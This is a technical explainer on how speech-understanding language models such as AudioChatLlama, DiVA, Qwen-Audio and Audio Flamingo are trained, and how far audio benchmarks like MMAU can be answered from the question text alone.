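A perplexity of 1 means the system gave every token in the response a probability of 100%, and a perplexity of 2 means its average uncertainty was that of a choice between two equally likely tokens. The inverse of perplexity is the typical probability the system gave the right token, so 1.383 corresponds to 72%.

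The cascade used a 36-layer conformer recogniser trained on the same audiobooks, followed by the same Llama. The second test set was trivia questions read by a speech synthesiser.

| System | Perplexity, audiobooks | Perplexity, spoken trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Llama with the correct transcript | 1.383 | 1.273 |
| Best cascade (WER 7.5% and 10.3%) | 1.575 | 1.709 |
| AudioChatLlama, 18 layers | 1.559 | 1.467 |
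| AudioChatLlama, 36 layers | 1.544 | 1.422 |

The difference is small on audiobooks but large on trivia, probably because the trivia questions contain many names that a recogniser trained on old books gets wrong.

The comparison favours AudioChatLlama in one respect, because its training directly lowered perplexity and the cascade's did not. Kang and Roy's simplest model, which like AudioChatLlama learned only to predict the reply, had a perplexity of 1.531 on clean recordings, compared with 1.608 for the language model given the correct text. Speech can't convey the text better than the text itself does, so training on replies made of the most probable tokens had probably made the system more confident about such replies in general. The same model had the lowest perplexity of all their variants but the worst scores for overlap with reference summaries. This effect could explain AudioChatLlama's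 small lead on audiobooks, but its lead on trivia is probably too large.

### Human ratings with fifty questions

Human evaluators then judged whether each system's answer agreed with a reference answer. Fathullah and colleagues grouped the questions into three levels by how badly the cascade's recogniser had transcribed them, and drew 50 from each level. They did this for both the synthesised trivia and a set of questions that people had recorded.

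| Questions | Recogniser's WER | Cascade | AudioChatLlama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthesised trivia | 37.5% | 40% | 52% |
| Synthesised trivia | 14.3% | 60% | 70% |
| Synthesised trivia | 4.3% | 80% | 80% |
| Recorded questions | 31.5% | 42% | 48% |
| Recorded questions | 13.3% | 50% | 58% |
| Recorded questions | 3.5% | 80% | 78% |

With only fifty questions, the margins of error are wide. The 95% range is about 38% to 66% for a score of 52%, and about 26% to 54% for a score of 40%. Because both systems answered the same questions, a more sensitive test can count only the questions that one system got right and the other got wrong. The 12-point lead amounts to six questions, but the percentages don't show how many questions each system alone got right. If AudioChatLlama alone was right on six and the cascade alone on none, a split that lopsided would occur by chance about 3% of the time.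 If the split was eight to two, it would occur about 11% of the time.

Across the four groups with many recognition errors, AudioChatLlama gave 114 correct answers out of 200 and the cascade gave 96. That is a lead of nine percentage points, with a 95% range from roughly −1 to 19 if the two sets of answers are treated as independent. The lead is probably real, since it appears in all four groups, but its size is very uncertain.

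Questions were put in the hardest group because the cascade's own recogniser had failed on them, and no questions were selected because AudioChatLlama's encoder had failed on them. This biases the comparison against the cascade in the hard groups and somewhat in its favour in the easy ones. The ratings support the claim that an audio-native model can handle speech that a particular recogniser fails on. They are weaker evidence of which system would do better on an ordinary mix of questions, and no evidence of how a cascade with a stronger recogniser would do.

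The same habit helped in one published example and hurt in another. In the first, a speaker asked how to add a GitHub fork with "git remote add". The recogniser wrote "gi hub reble fork" and "gi remote", so Llama gave instructions for a product called GiRemote, while AudioChatLlama answered the actual question. In the second, a speaker asked about Joseph Scaliger, a sixteenth-century French scholar, and his contribution to the understanding of history. The recogniser got every word right and Llama described Scaliger, but AudioChatLlama described Joseph Schumpeter, the Austrian-American economist.

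In both cases, Llama probably receives vectors that represent the sound only approximately, and uses its knowledge of what people usually ask about to work out the word. This works for GitHub, which is far more common than any similar-sounding name, but fails for Scaliger, whose name sounds like a more famous one.

### Matching probabilities as well as replies

A written reply contains only part of what the language model computed from the transcript. Suppose that, after reading the Raniero sentence, Llama gives the opening "Ah" a probability of 0.5 and "It" 0.3. Training on the reply alone rewards a higher probability for "Ah" and treats "It" as wrong. Matching the full set of probabilities, a form of knowledge distillation, teaches the encoder to reproduce the 0.3 for "It" as well. Kang and Roy added this to the ordinary penalty, and also trained the encoder to bring the hidden states in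 five of the language model's layers closer to those the text had produced. The combined training gave the best summaries overall.

*Distilling an End-to-End Voice Assistant Without Instruction Training Data* (Held, Li and colleagues, 2024) used only 3,500 hours of recordings to train DiVA, a voice assistant built on a frozen Llama 3. Training matched the final hidden states for speech and transcript at the first token of the response, and pulled the audio vectors towards the transcript's embeddings. In 522 blind comparisons, 53 people preferred DiVA to Qwen2-Audio 72% of the time. Without the pull towards the embeddings, the model still replied to the speech but ignored written instructions. When asked in writing to translate, it answered in the requested language 1.4% of the time, against 74% for the full version.

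DiVA inherited Llama 3's weaknesses as well as its strengths. Llama 3 tends to find humour in obviously serious text, and DiVA answered "yes" more than 90% of the time when asked whether a recording was humorous.

Cuervo, Seto and colleagues (2025), in *Closing the Gap Between Text and Speech Understanding in LLMs*, measured how far such systems fall short of the language models they are built on. Unlike AudioChatLlama's training, theirs also changes the language model, which can cause two problems. Misalignment is the difference between the adapted model's next-token probabilities for speech and for the same words as text. Forgetting is the difference between the adapted model and the original when both read text. Across many training runs on a three-billion-parameter model, misalignment alone accounted for about 75% of the variation in spoken-question scores.

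With ordinary next-token training on audiobooks and conversational recordings, misalignment grew as the researchers added data. With distillation, it fell toward an estimated floor of 0.13. For synthetic readings of varied educational web pages, the estimated floor was 0.04. More audiobooks would therefore have been of limited use to AudioChatLlama, because they rarely cover some subjects.

Cuervo and colleagues' remedy, SALAD, finds the topics on which speech and text predictions differ most and synthesises speech for those, adding only 1% to the speech data. This raised the small model's average on six spoken tests of knowledge and reasoning from 68.5% to 72.0%. The same language model reading a Whisper transcript scored 73.8%. Although DiVA was popular with users, it averaged only 52.6% on these harder questions, 26 points below its language model when given text.

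### Why tone and background sound drop out

All these methods take their targets from words. Suppose the traveller on the railway platform says "Great, the train is late" twice, once bitterly and once with delight at having time for coffee. The transcripts are identical, so Llama's response $g(x)$ and the target are too. Once the encoder has conveyed the words, conveying the bitterness cannot lower the loss, and will raise it if it makes Llama reply differently. The same applies to the barking dog. Kang and Roy acknowledge that their framework prevents the language model from using anything in the speech beyond its linguistic content.

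*TESU-LLM* (2025) takes modal invariance further, with an encoder that maps speech and text of the same meaning to the same vector. The rest of the system can therefore train on text alone and process speech only when in use. If the mapping were perfect, the two versions of "Great, the train is late" would be indistinguishable.

Fathullah and colleagues acknowledge that AudioChatLlama has "limited audio understanding". As a first step, they suggest replacing its small conformer with a richer encoder such as HuBERT, but that won't be enough if the problem is the training targets.

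*Batched Speech Decisions Without Decoding* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this kind of training teaches a system to recognise a speaker's gender. The researchers connected a frozen speech recogniser's encoder to a frozen Qwen3-32B through a small trainable connector. A simple probe could read the speaker's gender from the encoder's output with 97.5% accuracy, so the connector was receiving that information. They trained the connector by distillation on questions about the speaker's gender, using the language model's output on the transcript as the target. After 6,000 steps the system was right 53% of the time on 800 real recordings, about the level of guessing. A higher learning rate, a fresh start and testing on the training recordings made no real difference. When the researchers kept the same data and schedule but changed the loss to reward the correct answer letter, accuracy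 rose to 88–89%.

This confirms the argument, except that distillation had not erased the speaker's gender from the vectors that reached the language model. A probe could still predict it from them with at least 96% accuracy, but training had not rewarded the connector for putting it in a form that the language model could use.

When training can change the encoder itself, more information about the speech may be lost. Kang, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Frozen Large Language Models Can Perceive Paralinguistic Aspects of Speech*, started from an encoder that Meta had trained by alignment to words. A linear probe on its output vectors picked the correct speaking style out of 15 only 25% of the time. A more powerful classifier that read the encoder's intermediate layers reached 81%. Part of that difference comes from the better classifier, but it suggests that information about style was present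 in the middle layers and weakened towards the output.

Held and colleagues point out that an encoder might still learn something about tone indirectly, because tone often goes with particular words. DiVA beat its rivals at recognising emotion, but the researchers caution that many of the test sentences also express the emotion in words. No model did significantly better than chance at recognising sarcasm, where tone matters more.

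*Distilling Text LMs into Speech-to-Speech LMs by Matching Internal Text Predictions* (2026) provides stronger counter-evidence. Its model, distilled from a text model, was about as sensitive to emotion as the version without distillation. That model also produces speech, which may separately help preserve tone. The test measured emotion in the voice of the reply, but not whether the words had become more neutral.

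### Targets that describe more than the words

When the target response is generated from a transcript alone, training rewards the encoder only for capturing the words. To make the encoder capture emotion and tone as well, Kang and colleagues gave Llama 3 the transcript together with a label such as "happy" or "sarcastic", and told it to respond as if someone had spoken in that way. They then trained the encoder so that Llama, still frozen, would give the same response to the recording alone. When a laughing speaker described ripping their pants while climbing over a wall, the new model called it hilarious, while a version trained without the labels called it frustrating. A larger Llama model rated how well the replies took account of emotion, and the average rose from 5.6 to 7.6 out of 10. The test had only two speakers, both voice actors, so results with ordinary voices may be lower.

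*Minimizing Modality Gap from the Input Side* (2026) instead gives the language model a transcript and a separate stream of prosody vectors. In its ablations, the transcript supplied most of the content, and the prosody vectors added information missing from the words.

Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Is All You Need*, extended the idea to sound in general. They replace the transcript with a caption of the recording. A language model expands the caption into a free response, which becomes the training target for the recording. They train only a projector of about 31 million weights and keep the encoder and language model frozen. As in AudioChatLlama, the prompts contain no instruction. *AzeroS* (2026), which developed this approach for speech, explains that a model that sees an instruction during training can learn to guess the response from the instruction and neglect the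 audio.

The version with an encoder trained to classify sounds used 1,600 hours of audio and scored 80.8% on the sound questions of MMAU, a multiple-choice test covering speech, sounds and music. The best earlier open model, Audio-Flamingo 3, scored 79.6% after training on 34 times as much audio. On the larger version of the test, Audio-Flamingo 3 scored higher across all three areas combined, with 72.4% to 66.3%.

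Training works better when the system's own language model writes the target responses. A system built on Qwen3-8B scored 60.6% on MMAU when Qwen3-8B wrote the targets and 54.7% when Qwen2.5-7B wrote them. A frozen model can only be steered towards responses it would plausibly give, and it is harder to steer towards another model's responses. For this reason, Fathullah and colleagues used Llama-2-chat both to write the targets and as the language model in AudioChatLlama.

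Zhou and colleagues also argue on theoretical grounds that if a recording and a caption draw identical responses without any instruction, they must do so under every instruction, but this doesn't follow. A recording of three barks and the caption "a dog barks" could draw the same general remark about a dog, yet only the recording would help answer how many times it barked. DiVA's failure to follow written instructions when trained on replies alone also suggests the claim is wrong. The benchmark scores are better evidence for the method than this argument.

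Performance is still weakest on speech. The version with Whisper's encoder scored 60.4% on MMAU's speech questions, against 77.2% for ALARM, a smaller open model. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the small share of speech in their data and to captions that describe it in too little detail. Further training on spoken questions raised the speech score by 5.1 points but lowered the sound score by 4.8 and the music score by 4.2. A single small projector handles every kind of audio, so improving performance on one kind can reduce it on the others.

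## How Qwen-Audio was trained on speech, sounds and music together

When Zhou and colleagues gave their projector extra training on spoken questions, its scores on sound and music fell. Chu and colleagues faced a similar conflict between tasks when they built Qwen-Audio, and they attributed it to the text paired with the recordings. Different groups had collected the speech, sound and music datasets for different purposes and annotated them in different ways.

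If the platform recording appeared in four datasets, a speech recognition dataset would pair it with "Great, the train is late", a captioning dataset with "A man speaks while a dog barks", an emotion dataset with "anger", and a translation dataset with "Toll, der Zug hat Verspätung". All four are correct, but the encoder produces the same 75 vectors each time, so the vectors don't determine which text the model should write. Chu and colleagues call this the one-to-many problem. Datasets for the same task can also differ, since some transcripts give the time of every word and others give no times.

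If training draws equally on the four datasets, the model's best prediction for the first token gives each of the four openings a probability of 0.25. The penalty is then $-\ln 0.25$, or 1.39, however well the vectors represent the sound. Each dataset also pushes the weights towards its own kind of answer, which partly undoes what the model learned from the others.

Earlier projects had either trained only on groups of similar tasks or given every dataset its own ID number. With grouping, training on one group can't improve performance on another. An ID removes the ambiguity, but it doesn't indicate that two datasets both contain, for example, English transcripts.

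### Six pieces of text before the answer

Whisper had placed tags before each transcript to mark the language, whether to transcribe or translate, and whether to include timestamps. Chu and colleagues extended this scheme to all kinds of audio.

The opening tag marks the start of a transcript for tasks that must follow the spoken words, such as recognition and translation, and the start of an analysis for all other tasks. The next tag gives the language of the speech, which the model learns to predict as one of eight languages, or as "unknown" if the audio contains no speech. The task tag is transcribe, translate, caption, analysis, or question-answer, and the question follows the question-answer tag. Another tag gives the language of the output, and another turns word timestamps on or off. An output instruction then specifies the format, and the answer begins.

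| Position | Platform recording, for transcription | Thunder, for captioning |
|---|---|---|
| Transcription or analysis | start of transcripts | start of analysis |
| Language of the audio | English | unknown |
| Task | transcribe | caption |
| Language of the output | English | English |
| Timestamps | no timestamps | no timestamps |
| Output instruction | write the spoken words | describe the sound in a sentence |
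| Answer | Great, the train is late. | Thunder rumbles in the distance. |

The tags follow the published rules, but the wording of the last two rows is only illustrative. With these tags, each of the four answers to the platform recording has its own prefix, which removes the otherwise unavoidable penalty of 1.39.

Some tasks also share tags. A question about the speaker's mood would begin with "start of analysis", like the thunder caption, and continue with "English", like the transcript. Chu and colleagues wanted similar tasks to share as many tags as possible, so that training on one would help the model with the others, and to differ only enough that the model would not confuse their outputs.

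The "unknown" tag gives the model some training in detecting when nobody is speaking. The model has to determine this from the sound, because the opening tag "start of analysis" also comes before speech tasks such as emotion recognition. Even after correctly producing "unknown", the model may still describe sounds that the recording does not contain.

### Encoder first, language model second

In the first stage of training, Chu and colleagues froze the 7.7-billion-parameter language model and trained only the encoder. This stage ran for 500,000 steps of 120 examples each, or 60 million examples. Speech recognition had 30,000 hours of audio and music captioning had 25,000, but emotion recognition and question answering about sounds had less than 1,000 hours each.

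The encoder does not receive the tags, so the same vectors for a recording must let the frozen language model write a transcript after one tag sequence and name an emotion after another. When the BLSP researchers trained only on transcripts, their adapter learned vectors that triggered transcription whatever the instruction. Training on thirty tasks should prevent this, because vectors that always triggered transcription would produce poor captions. The tags were new to the language model, but Chu and colleagues do not say whether they trained embeddings for them while the rest of the model was frozen.

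In the second stage, the researchers froze the encoder and trained the language model on 20,000 examples of instructions and responses to produce the chat version, Qwen-Audio-Chat. Training ran for 8,000 steps of 128 examples each, about fifty passes through the set. The researchers wrote demonstrations for each task by hand and used GPT-3.5 to write more questions and answers from the datasets' text labels. GPT-3.5 had no access to the recordings, so its questions could cover only what the labels mentioned. From the label "dog barking", for example, it could write questions about a dog but not about an echo in the recording. The researchers also added dialogues, some about several recordings, and text-only instructions to preserve the model's ordinary chat ability.

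One published example uses a recording of the sentence "Won't you draw up, gentlemen." The first answer quotes the words, and the next says the speaker sounds disgusted. Nothing in the words suggests disgust, so the example trains the language model to use tone of voice. AudioChatLlama's method could not have produced this example, because its targets came from transcripts. But the encoder was now frozen, so the model could not recover any cue the encoder had lost in the first stage.

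### Training on the time of every word

With the timestamps tag on, the model writes a start time before each word of the transcript and an end time after it, whereas Whisper timed only whole sentences. On an industrial test set, Qwen-Audio's times were off by an average of 51.5 milliseconds, a little more than the 40 milliseconds that one of its audio vectors covers. A conventional alignment program was off by 60.3 milliseconds, even though it was given the correct transcript.

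Chu and colleagues then trained a version without the word-time task and kept the rest the same. Both versions were trained on the same recordings, because the task reuses the audio from speech recognition.

| Test | Without word times | With word times |
|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech test-clean, English (WER) | 2.22% | 2.04% |
| LibriSpeech test-other, harder English (WER) | 4.21% | 4.19% |
| AISHELL-1 test, Mandarin (WER) | 1.71% | 1.29% |
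| ClothoAQA, questions about sounds (accuracy) | 56.48% | 57.95% |
| MusicAVQA, audio questions on music (accuracy) | 70.27% | 72.11% |

The Mandarin result is the clearest, with about a quarter fewer errors. The gain on test-other is negligible, and the gains on sounds and music are under two percentage points. Chu and colleagues report one run of each version, so some of these differences may be due to chance. All nine measurements moved in the same direction, which is reassuring, but this is weaker evidence than nine separate experiments because the same two models produced every pair.

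The gains on sounds and music are more surprising, since the added task involved only speech. The researchers' explanation is that writing timestamps teaches the model to locate things in a recording, and that this skill carries over to other audio. For example, the model could decide whether a dog barked by trying to find when it barked. The experiment fits this explanation but doesn't test it directly, because the model could also have improved from extra, harder practice on the same speech.

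### The results in 2023

Qwen-Audio's word error rate was 2.0% on LibriSpeech's clean test and 1.3% on a Mandarin test. It also did much better than earlier general models on non-speech sound. It recognised vocal sounds such as coughs and laughter with 92.9% accuracy, compared with 60.4% for Pengi, an earlier audio-language model. On one test of acoustic scenes, it scored 64.9%, compared with Pengi's 35.3%.

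Qwen-Audio did much worse on emotion. On MELD, a set of lines from the television series *Friends*, it picked the correct emotion out of seven 55.7% of the time, against 54.2% for WavLM-large, a speech encoder. About 48% of the test lines are labelled neutral, so a system that always answered "neutral" would score less than eight points lower than Qwen-Audio. The training data included under 1,000 hours of emotion data, so it might have seemed that more data would fix the problem.

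### From tags to ordinary sentences

Tags solve the one-to-many problem in training, but users type their requests in ordinary sentences. In *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) replaced the tags with natural-language prompts to make the first stage of training more like later use. They found that this improved generalisation and instruction following, but they give no figures that isolate the change. Qwen2-Audio also had more data and a newer Whisper encoder, so its overall gains can't show whether the prompts helped.

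A fine-tuning stage then trained the model for two uses together, spoken conversation with the user and answering the user's questions about a recording. The model has to determine which applies. If a clip has keyboard typing followed by a voice asking "What is this sound?", the model should treat the voice as the question and the typing as the sound being asked about.

A last stage used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs of responses that people have marked as good and bad. For an input $x$ with a good response $y_w$ and a bad one $y_l$, the penalty is

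$$\mathcal{L} = -\ln \sigma\left(\beta \ln \frac{P_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \ln \frac{P_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{P_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

where $P_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this stage, $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the preferences count. At the start both ratios are 1 and the penalty is $-\ln 0.5$, or 0.69. With $\beta$ at 1, doubling the probability of the good response and halving that of the bad one lowers the penalty to 0.22.

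On AIR-Bench, a test in which GPT-4 grades free-form answers from 0 to 10, the speech score rose from Qwen-Audio's 6.47 to 7.18 and the music score from 5.52 to 6.79. The score for environmental sound barely changed, from 6.95 to 6.99. Accuracy on MELD, an emotion recognition test, was 55.3%, slightly lower than Qwen-Audio's. The researchers consider some emotion test sets too limited to reflect real use, and give more weight to AIR-Bench.

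### More data, and a different order of freezing

*Qwen2.5-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes three training stages for the next model. The encoders first trained with a frozen language model, then all the parts trained together, and the last stage used long sequences. The second stage included 300 billion audio tokens, compared with 0.77 trillion for the same stage in *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* and 1.99 trillion in *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report*. Each audio token covers more time in each newer model, so the amount of audio grew faster than the token counts. If every token stands for one encoder vector, the totals are roughly 3 million, 17 million and 88 million hours.

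Qwen3-Omni also used many wordings of the prompt for each task, whereas Qwen2.5-Omni used a single prompt per task, which is close to a tag written out in words.

The Qwen Team also later questioned a training step similar to Qwen-Audio's first stage. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the encoder and its projector were trained together while the language model was frozen. The Qwen3-Omni report warns that the encoder may then compensate for the frozen model's limitations, which can make its perception worse. For example, the encoder might learn to represent a sour tone of voice with vectors that lead the language model to write "angry", and lose the finer differences between sour tones. Qwen3-Omni trains the projector alone, then the encoder, and then unfreezes the language model.

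Alibaba's newest speech recognition family reverses the training order used in 2023. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR Technical Report* (2026) describes an encoder that learns first from unlabelled speech, by predicting masked stretches of it, and then from transcripts. The researchers freeze this encoder while the projector and the language model train on about 20 million hours of audio, mostly speech recognition data. In a shorter stage on about a million hours of better data, they drop any recording whose existing transcript differs from a second recogniser's by a WER above 30%. The encoder trains again only in the instruction stage, when the language model is frozen apart from low-rank adapters. The order may have changed because the borrowed encoder had the most to learn in 2023, while an encoder already trained on tens of millions of hours is worth protecting.

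One member of this family, Qwen-Audio-3.1-ASR-Next, also learns to caption audio, answer questions about it, and find the start and end of any sound the user describes. This last task extends Qwen-Audio's word-level timestamps to other sounds, such as barks and door slams.

While building Qwen3.5-Omni, the team found that even after training on large amounts of audio, the model answered spoken questions substantially worse than typed ones. The team therefore had the model answer the text version of each question and used that answer as the target for the spoken version. This applies AudioChatLlama's principle near the end of training. It also doesn't reward the model for conveying tone, but the damage is probably smaller here because the model has already trained on many tasks that depend on the sound itself.

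### Audio Flamingo, a separate line

NVIDIA developed its Audio Flamingo models independently of Alibaba's and addressed the one-to-many problem in a similar way. *Audio Flamingo 2* (2025) converts classification and captioning datasets into questions and answers, so that each question indicates the kind of answer expected. For example, "How would you describe the scene from the audio?" calls for a caption, and "What is the correct order of sounds in the audio?" calls for a sequence.

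The researchers also made new captions from datasets of described videos. Video descriptions can mention things that make no sound, so the researchers used further prompts to clean the captions and remove implausible acoustic details. Errors that remained would teach the model to report sounds that are not in the recording.

Its successor, Audio Flamingo 3, used about 54,000 hours of audio, going by the ratio that Zhou and colleagues give, far less than the Qwen models of the same year. On RUL-MuchoMusic, a test of questions about music, the Qwen3-Omni report lists it at 47.6%, compared with 47.3% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 52.0% for Qwen3-Omni. So in 2025, a small, carefully prepared dataset could still match one many times its size, at least on music. Qwen3.5-Omni's larger version reached 72.4% the following year.

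### Judgements without written answers

Alibaba released Qwen-Audio-Jev with open weights on 30 November 2026, according to 凤凰网's *阿里千问发布Qwen-Audio-Jev模型* (2026). The model chooses, judges and scores without generating text. Its technical report, *Qwen-Audio-Jev* (2026), describes an input consisting of the question, the permitted answers, the recording and a special decision token, in that order. Because the question comes before the recording, the backbone can take the question into account as it processes the sound, whereas in Qwen-Audio-Chat's dialogues the question came after the recording.

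The backbone runs once, and a small decision head reads the vector $h$ at the decision token. For a question with $N$ options, the head computes a score $z_i$ for each option as a weighted sum of the numbers in $h$, plus a constant, and turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j}}$$

If the options for the platform speaker's mood are "pleased", "annoyed" and "neutral", with scores of 0.5, 2 and 1, the probabilities are 14%, 63% and 23%. The decision head can handle up to 64 options, and similar readouts give the probability that a statement is true or a rating on a scale of up to ten levels. A chat model that answers with a single letter needs about as little computation, but the decision head always outputs a usable set of probabilities, with no text to interpret.

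This design also handles the one-to-many problem. Each training example has one question, its permitted answers and one label, and affects only the readout that the question needs. The model can therefore train on a dataset with only emotion labels alongside one with only speaker identities. The order of the options is shuffled during training so that the model doesn't favour a position in the list.

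An earlier model, *AudioJev* (2026), scored 68.88% on MMAU with a single-pass classifier. The larger version of Qwen-Audio-Jev, which has a 35-billion-parameter backbone, scores 79.23% on MMAU and 82.38% on MMSU, a test of spoken language understanding. The larger version of Qwen3.5-Omni, which writes its answers and has hundreds of billions of parameters, scores 82.2% and 82.8% on the same tests. The gap is much wider on MMAR, whose questions combine several cues. Qwen-Audio-Jev scores 67.70% there and Qwen3.5-Omni scores 80.0%. Qwen-Audio-Jev has no room for step-by-step reasoning, which may explain part of this gap, and its smaller size may explain another part.

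The model's accuracy varies widely between tasks. It is 99.1% at identifying which of 20 languages a person is speaking, 94.2% at deciding whether two recordings have the same speaker, and only 69% on a test of detecting synthetic speech. On PodSarc, a test of sarcasm in podcasts, the model and the version with a 0.8-billion-parameter backbone both score 99.86%. Sarcasm is subtle, so such a high score from so small a model probably means that something else distinguishes the sarcastic recordings from the others.

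Emotion recognition has barely improved in three years, while transcription errors have nearly halved.

| Model | LibriSpeech test-clean (WER) | MELD (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio (2023) | 2.0% | 55.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio (2024) | 1.6% | 55.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni (2025) | 1.7% | 57.0% |
| Qwen3-Omni (2025) | 1.2% | not given |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus (2026) | 1.1% | not given |
| Qwen-Audio-Jev (2026) | not given | 56.9% |

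Qwen-Audio-Jev's macro-F1 on MELD is 38.8%. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the scores for each emotion, so rare emotions count as much as common ones. Always answering "neutral" would score about 9%, so the model recognises other emotions, but unevenly.

A shortage of emotion data no longer looks like a sufficient explanation, since the Jev report lists MELD itself as a source of training labels. The test may be part of the problem. A line of sitcom dialogue is often only a few words long, and its emotion can depend on the surrounding scene, which a model given only that line does not hear.

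## How far benchmark scores measure listening

MELD's sitcom lines may contain too little information for a model to name the emotion. But in the multiple-choice tests that most builders now use to compare audio-native models, the question and its options sometimes reveal the answer, so a model can pick it without using the recording.

### Four tests and their leading scores

*MMAU* (2024) introduced the oldest of the four main tests, which has 10,000 clips of speech, environmental sound and music. Of its 27 kinds of task, 16 require reasoning and 11 require extracting information from the clip. Many papers report results only on test-mini, a subset of 1,000 questions. MMAR's 1,000 questions come from internet videos in which speech, sound and music often overlap, and are divided into signal, perception, semantic and cultural layers. MMSU covers only speech. Its 5,000 questions concern both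 what people say and how they say it, in 47 tasks that range from syntax to emotion.

*MMAU-Pro* (Kumar, Sedláček and colleagues, 2025) was designed to be a harder test, with 5,305 questions on 49 skills. The recordings run up to ten minutes, some questions involve two or three recordings, and the multiple-choice questions have up to ten options. Another 625 questions require a free answer, and 87 contain spoken instructions, for example about the length of the reply. Experts collected the recordings and wrote the questions and wrong options by hand. People who took the test scored 77.9%.

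| Test | Questions | Average clip | Leading score | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 10,000 | 10 s | 82.2% | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus |
| MMAR | 1,000 | 19 s | 83.7% | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| MMSU | 5,000 | 7 s | 82.8% | Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus |
| MMAU-Pro | 5,305 | 124 s | 70.9% | WeMM-Video-9B |

The *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* gives the leading scores on MMAU, MMAR and MMSU. The MMAU-Pro score comes from *WeMM-Video* (2026), which describes a family of open models for video and sound. Small differences between top scores mean little. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* reports 82.2% on MMAU for version 3.0 and 81.6% for version 3.1, but that gap is within the margin of error, which is about 2.4 points either way for a score near 82% on 1,000 questions.

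### The moo question

One MMAU item reads "Based on the given audio, identify the source of the moo sound." Anyone who knows the word "moo" can choose the cow without listening. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (Foo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses this item to illustrate text prior, the extent to which a model can solve a test from the question, the options and general knowledge alone. If the question were "Which animal can you hear?" and the options were a cow, a horse, a dog and a sheep, a model without the recording could do little better than guess.

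Text prior is how far a model can answer from the question alone, while text-sufficiency is whether a transcript of the audio is enough. If a traveller on the platform says that the next train leaves at ten past four, a model can answer "When does the next train leave?" from a transcript, but not from the question alone. It can answer "Which animal moos?" without even a transcript.

### Eight models with the sound removed

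Foo and colleagues measured text prior by testing eight audio-native models on MMAU's test-mini, MMAR and MMAU-Pro. Each model answered first with the recording, then with only the question and its options. The researchers also gave the written questions to each model's backbone as it was before audio training. In the tests without audio, they left out the recording instead of using a silent clip, because earlier work had found that silence can itself change a model's answers.

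| Test | With audio | Without audio | Backbone alone | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 68.6% | 44.6% | 37.4% | 25.0% |
| MMAR | 56.5% | 34.2% | 30.4% | 25.0% |
| MMAU-Pro, multiple choice | 50.0% | 36.0% | 29.5% | 25.9% |

All three tests can be partly solved without sound, MMAU most of all. The backbone language models beat chance on MMAU by an average of 12 points without the audio.

After audio training, most of the models scored higher without the recordings than their backbones had. Audio Flamingo 3 and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B share a backbone, which scored 45.5% on MMAU by itself. With the recordings, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 75.0% and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 74.8%. Without them, Audio Flamingo 3 scored 60.9% and Qwen2.5-Omni-7B scored 48.7%. The recordings therefore added about 14 points to Audio Flamingo 3's score and 26 to Qwen2.5-Omni-7B's, a difference that a leaderboard would not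 show.

Training on many questions about audio may have taught Audio Flamingo 3 which answers such questions usually have. Its training data may also have included some of the test material, since Kumar and colleagues note that MMAU reused existing datasets. The scores don't distinguish between these explanations.

A high score without audio shows that some questions are poor evidence of listening, but not that Audio Flamingo 3 ignores sound. A model that could guess "cow" from the word "moo" may still recognise the animal when it gets the recording. Testing whether the model uses the recording on those questions takes a different experiment, such as replacing the moo with a bark.

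### Subtracting lucky guesses

Foo and colleagues divide each score without audio by the score with audio. On average, the models kept 65.1% of their score on MMAU, 60.5% on MMAR and 72.1% on MMAU-Pro, which gives the headline range of 60–72%.

Those figures include lucky guesses. A model that learned nothing from the written questions and guessed at random would score 25% on MMAU without audio. If it scored 68.6% with audio, it would appear to have kept 36% of its performance. The same calculation gives 44% on MMAR and 52% on MMAU-Pro. The lower the score with audio, the larger the share that guessing appears to preserve, so a hard test can seem to depend less on listening than an easy one.

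A simple correction treats a model as knowing the answer to a share $k$ of the questions and guessing blindly on the others. With a chance level of $c$, its accuracy $a$ is then

$$a = k + (1-k)\,c, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{a-c}{1-c}$$

On MMAU, this gives 58% of the questions known with audio and 26% without, so 45% of the score with audio (26/58) remains when the audio is removed.

| Test | Share kept, as published | Share a pure guesser would keep | Share kept after subtracting chance |
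|---|---|---|---|
| MMAU | 65.1% | 36% | 45% |
| MMAR | 60.5% | 44% | 29% |
| MMAU-Pro | 72.1% | 52% | 42% |

MMAU-Pro looked like the test most open to shortcuts before the correction, but it now looks slightly less open to them than MMAU. MMAR looks the least open by a wide margin.

The share of a score that remains without audio varies far more between models than between tests. On MMAU, DeSTA2.5-Audio keeps 43% of its raw score without audio but only 8% after subtracting chance, so nearly all of its performance depends on the recording. For Audio Flamingo 3, the corrected share is still 72%. An average over eight models is therefore a poor guide to any one of them.

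The correction also has a weakness, because it assumes that a model without audio makes a proper guess. On MMAU-Pro, the backbones of DeSTA2.5-Audio and Voxtral-Mini-3B scored 20.3% and 20.0%, well below the chance level of 25.9%. Guessing wouldn't produce such low scores on thousands of questions. A more likely cause is that these models sometimes declined to answer without the recording, or gave a reply that matched no option. Where that happened, the score without audio understates how much the text reveals about the answers.

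Luck also affects the researchers' count of questions that need audio, meaning those that a model got right with the recording and wrong without it. These made up 29.1% of MMAU, 30.4% of MMAR and 22.2% of MMAU-Pro. The averages imply that on another 5%, 8% and 8% of questions, respectively, the models were right only without the recording. Foo and colleagues call these cases audio-harmful, and sound may have misled the models on some of them. But a model that guesses both times should be right only with the recording as often as it is right only without it. Lucky guesses could therefore account for up to about a third of the MMAU-Pro questions that seemed to need audio.

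### How much of the recording the models need

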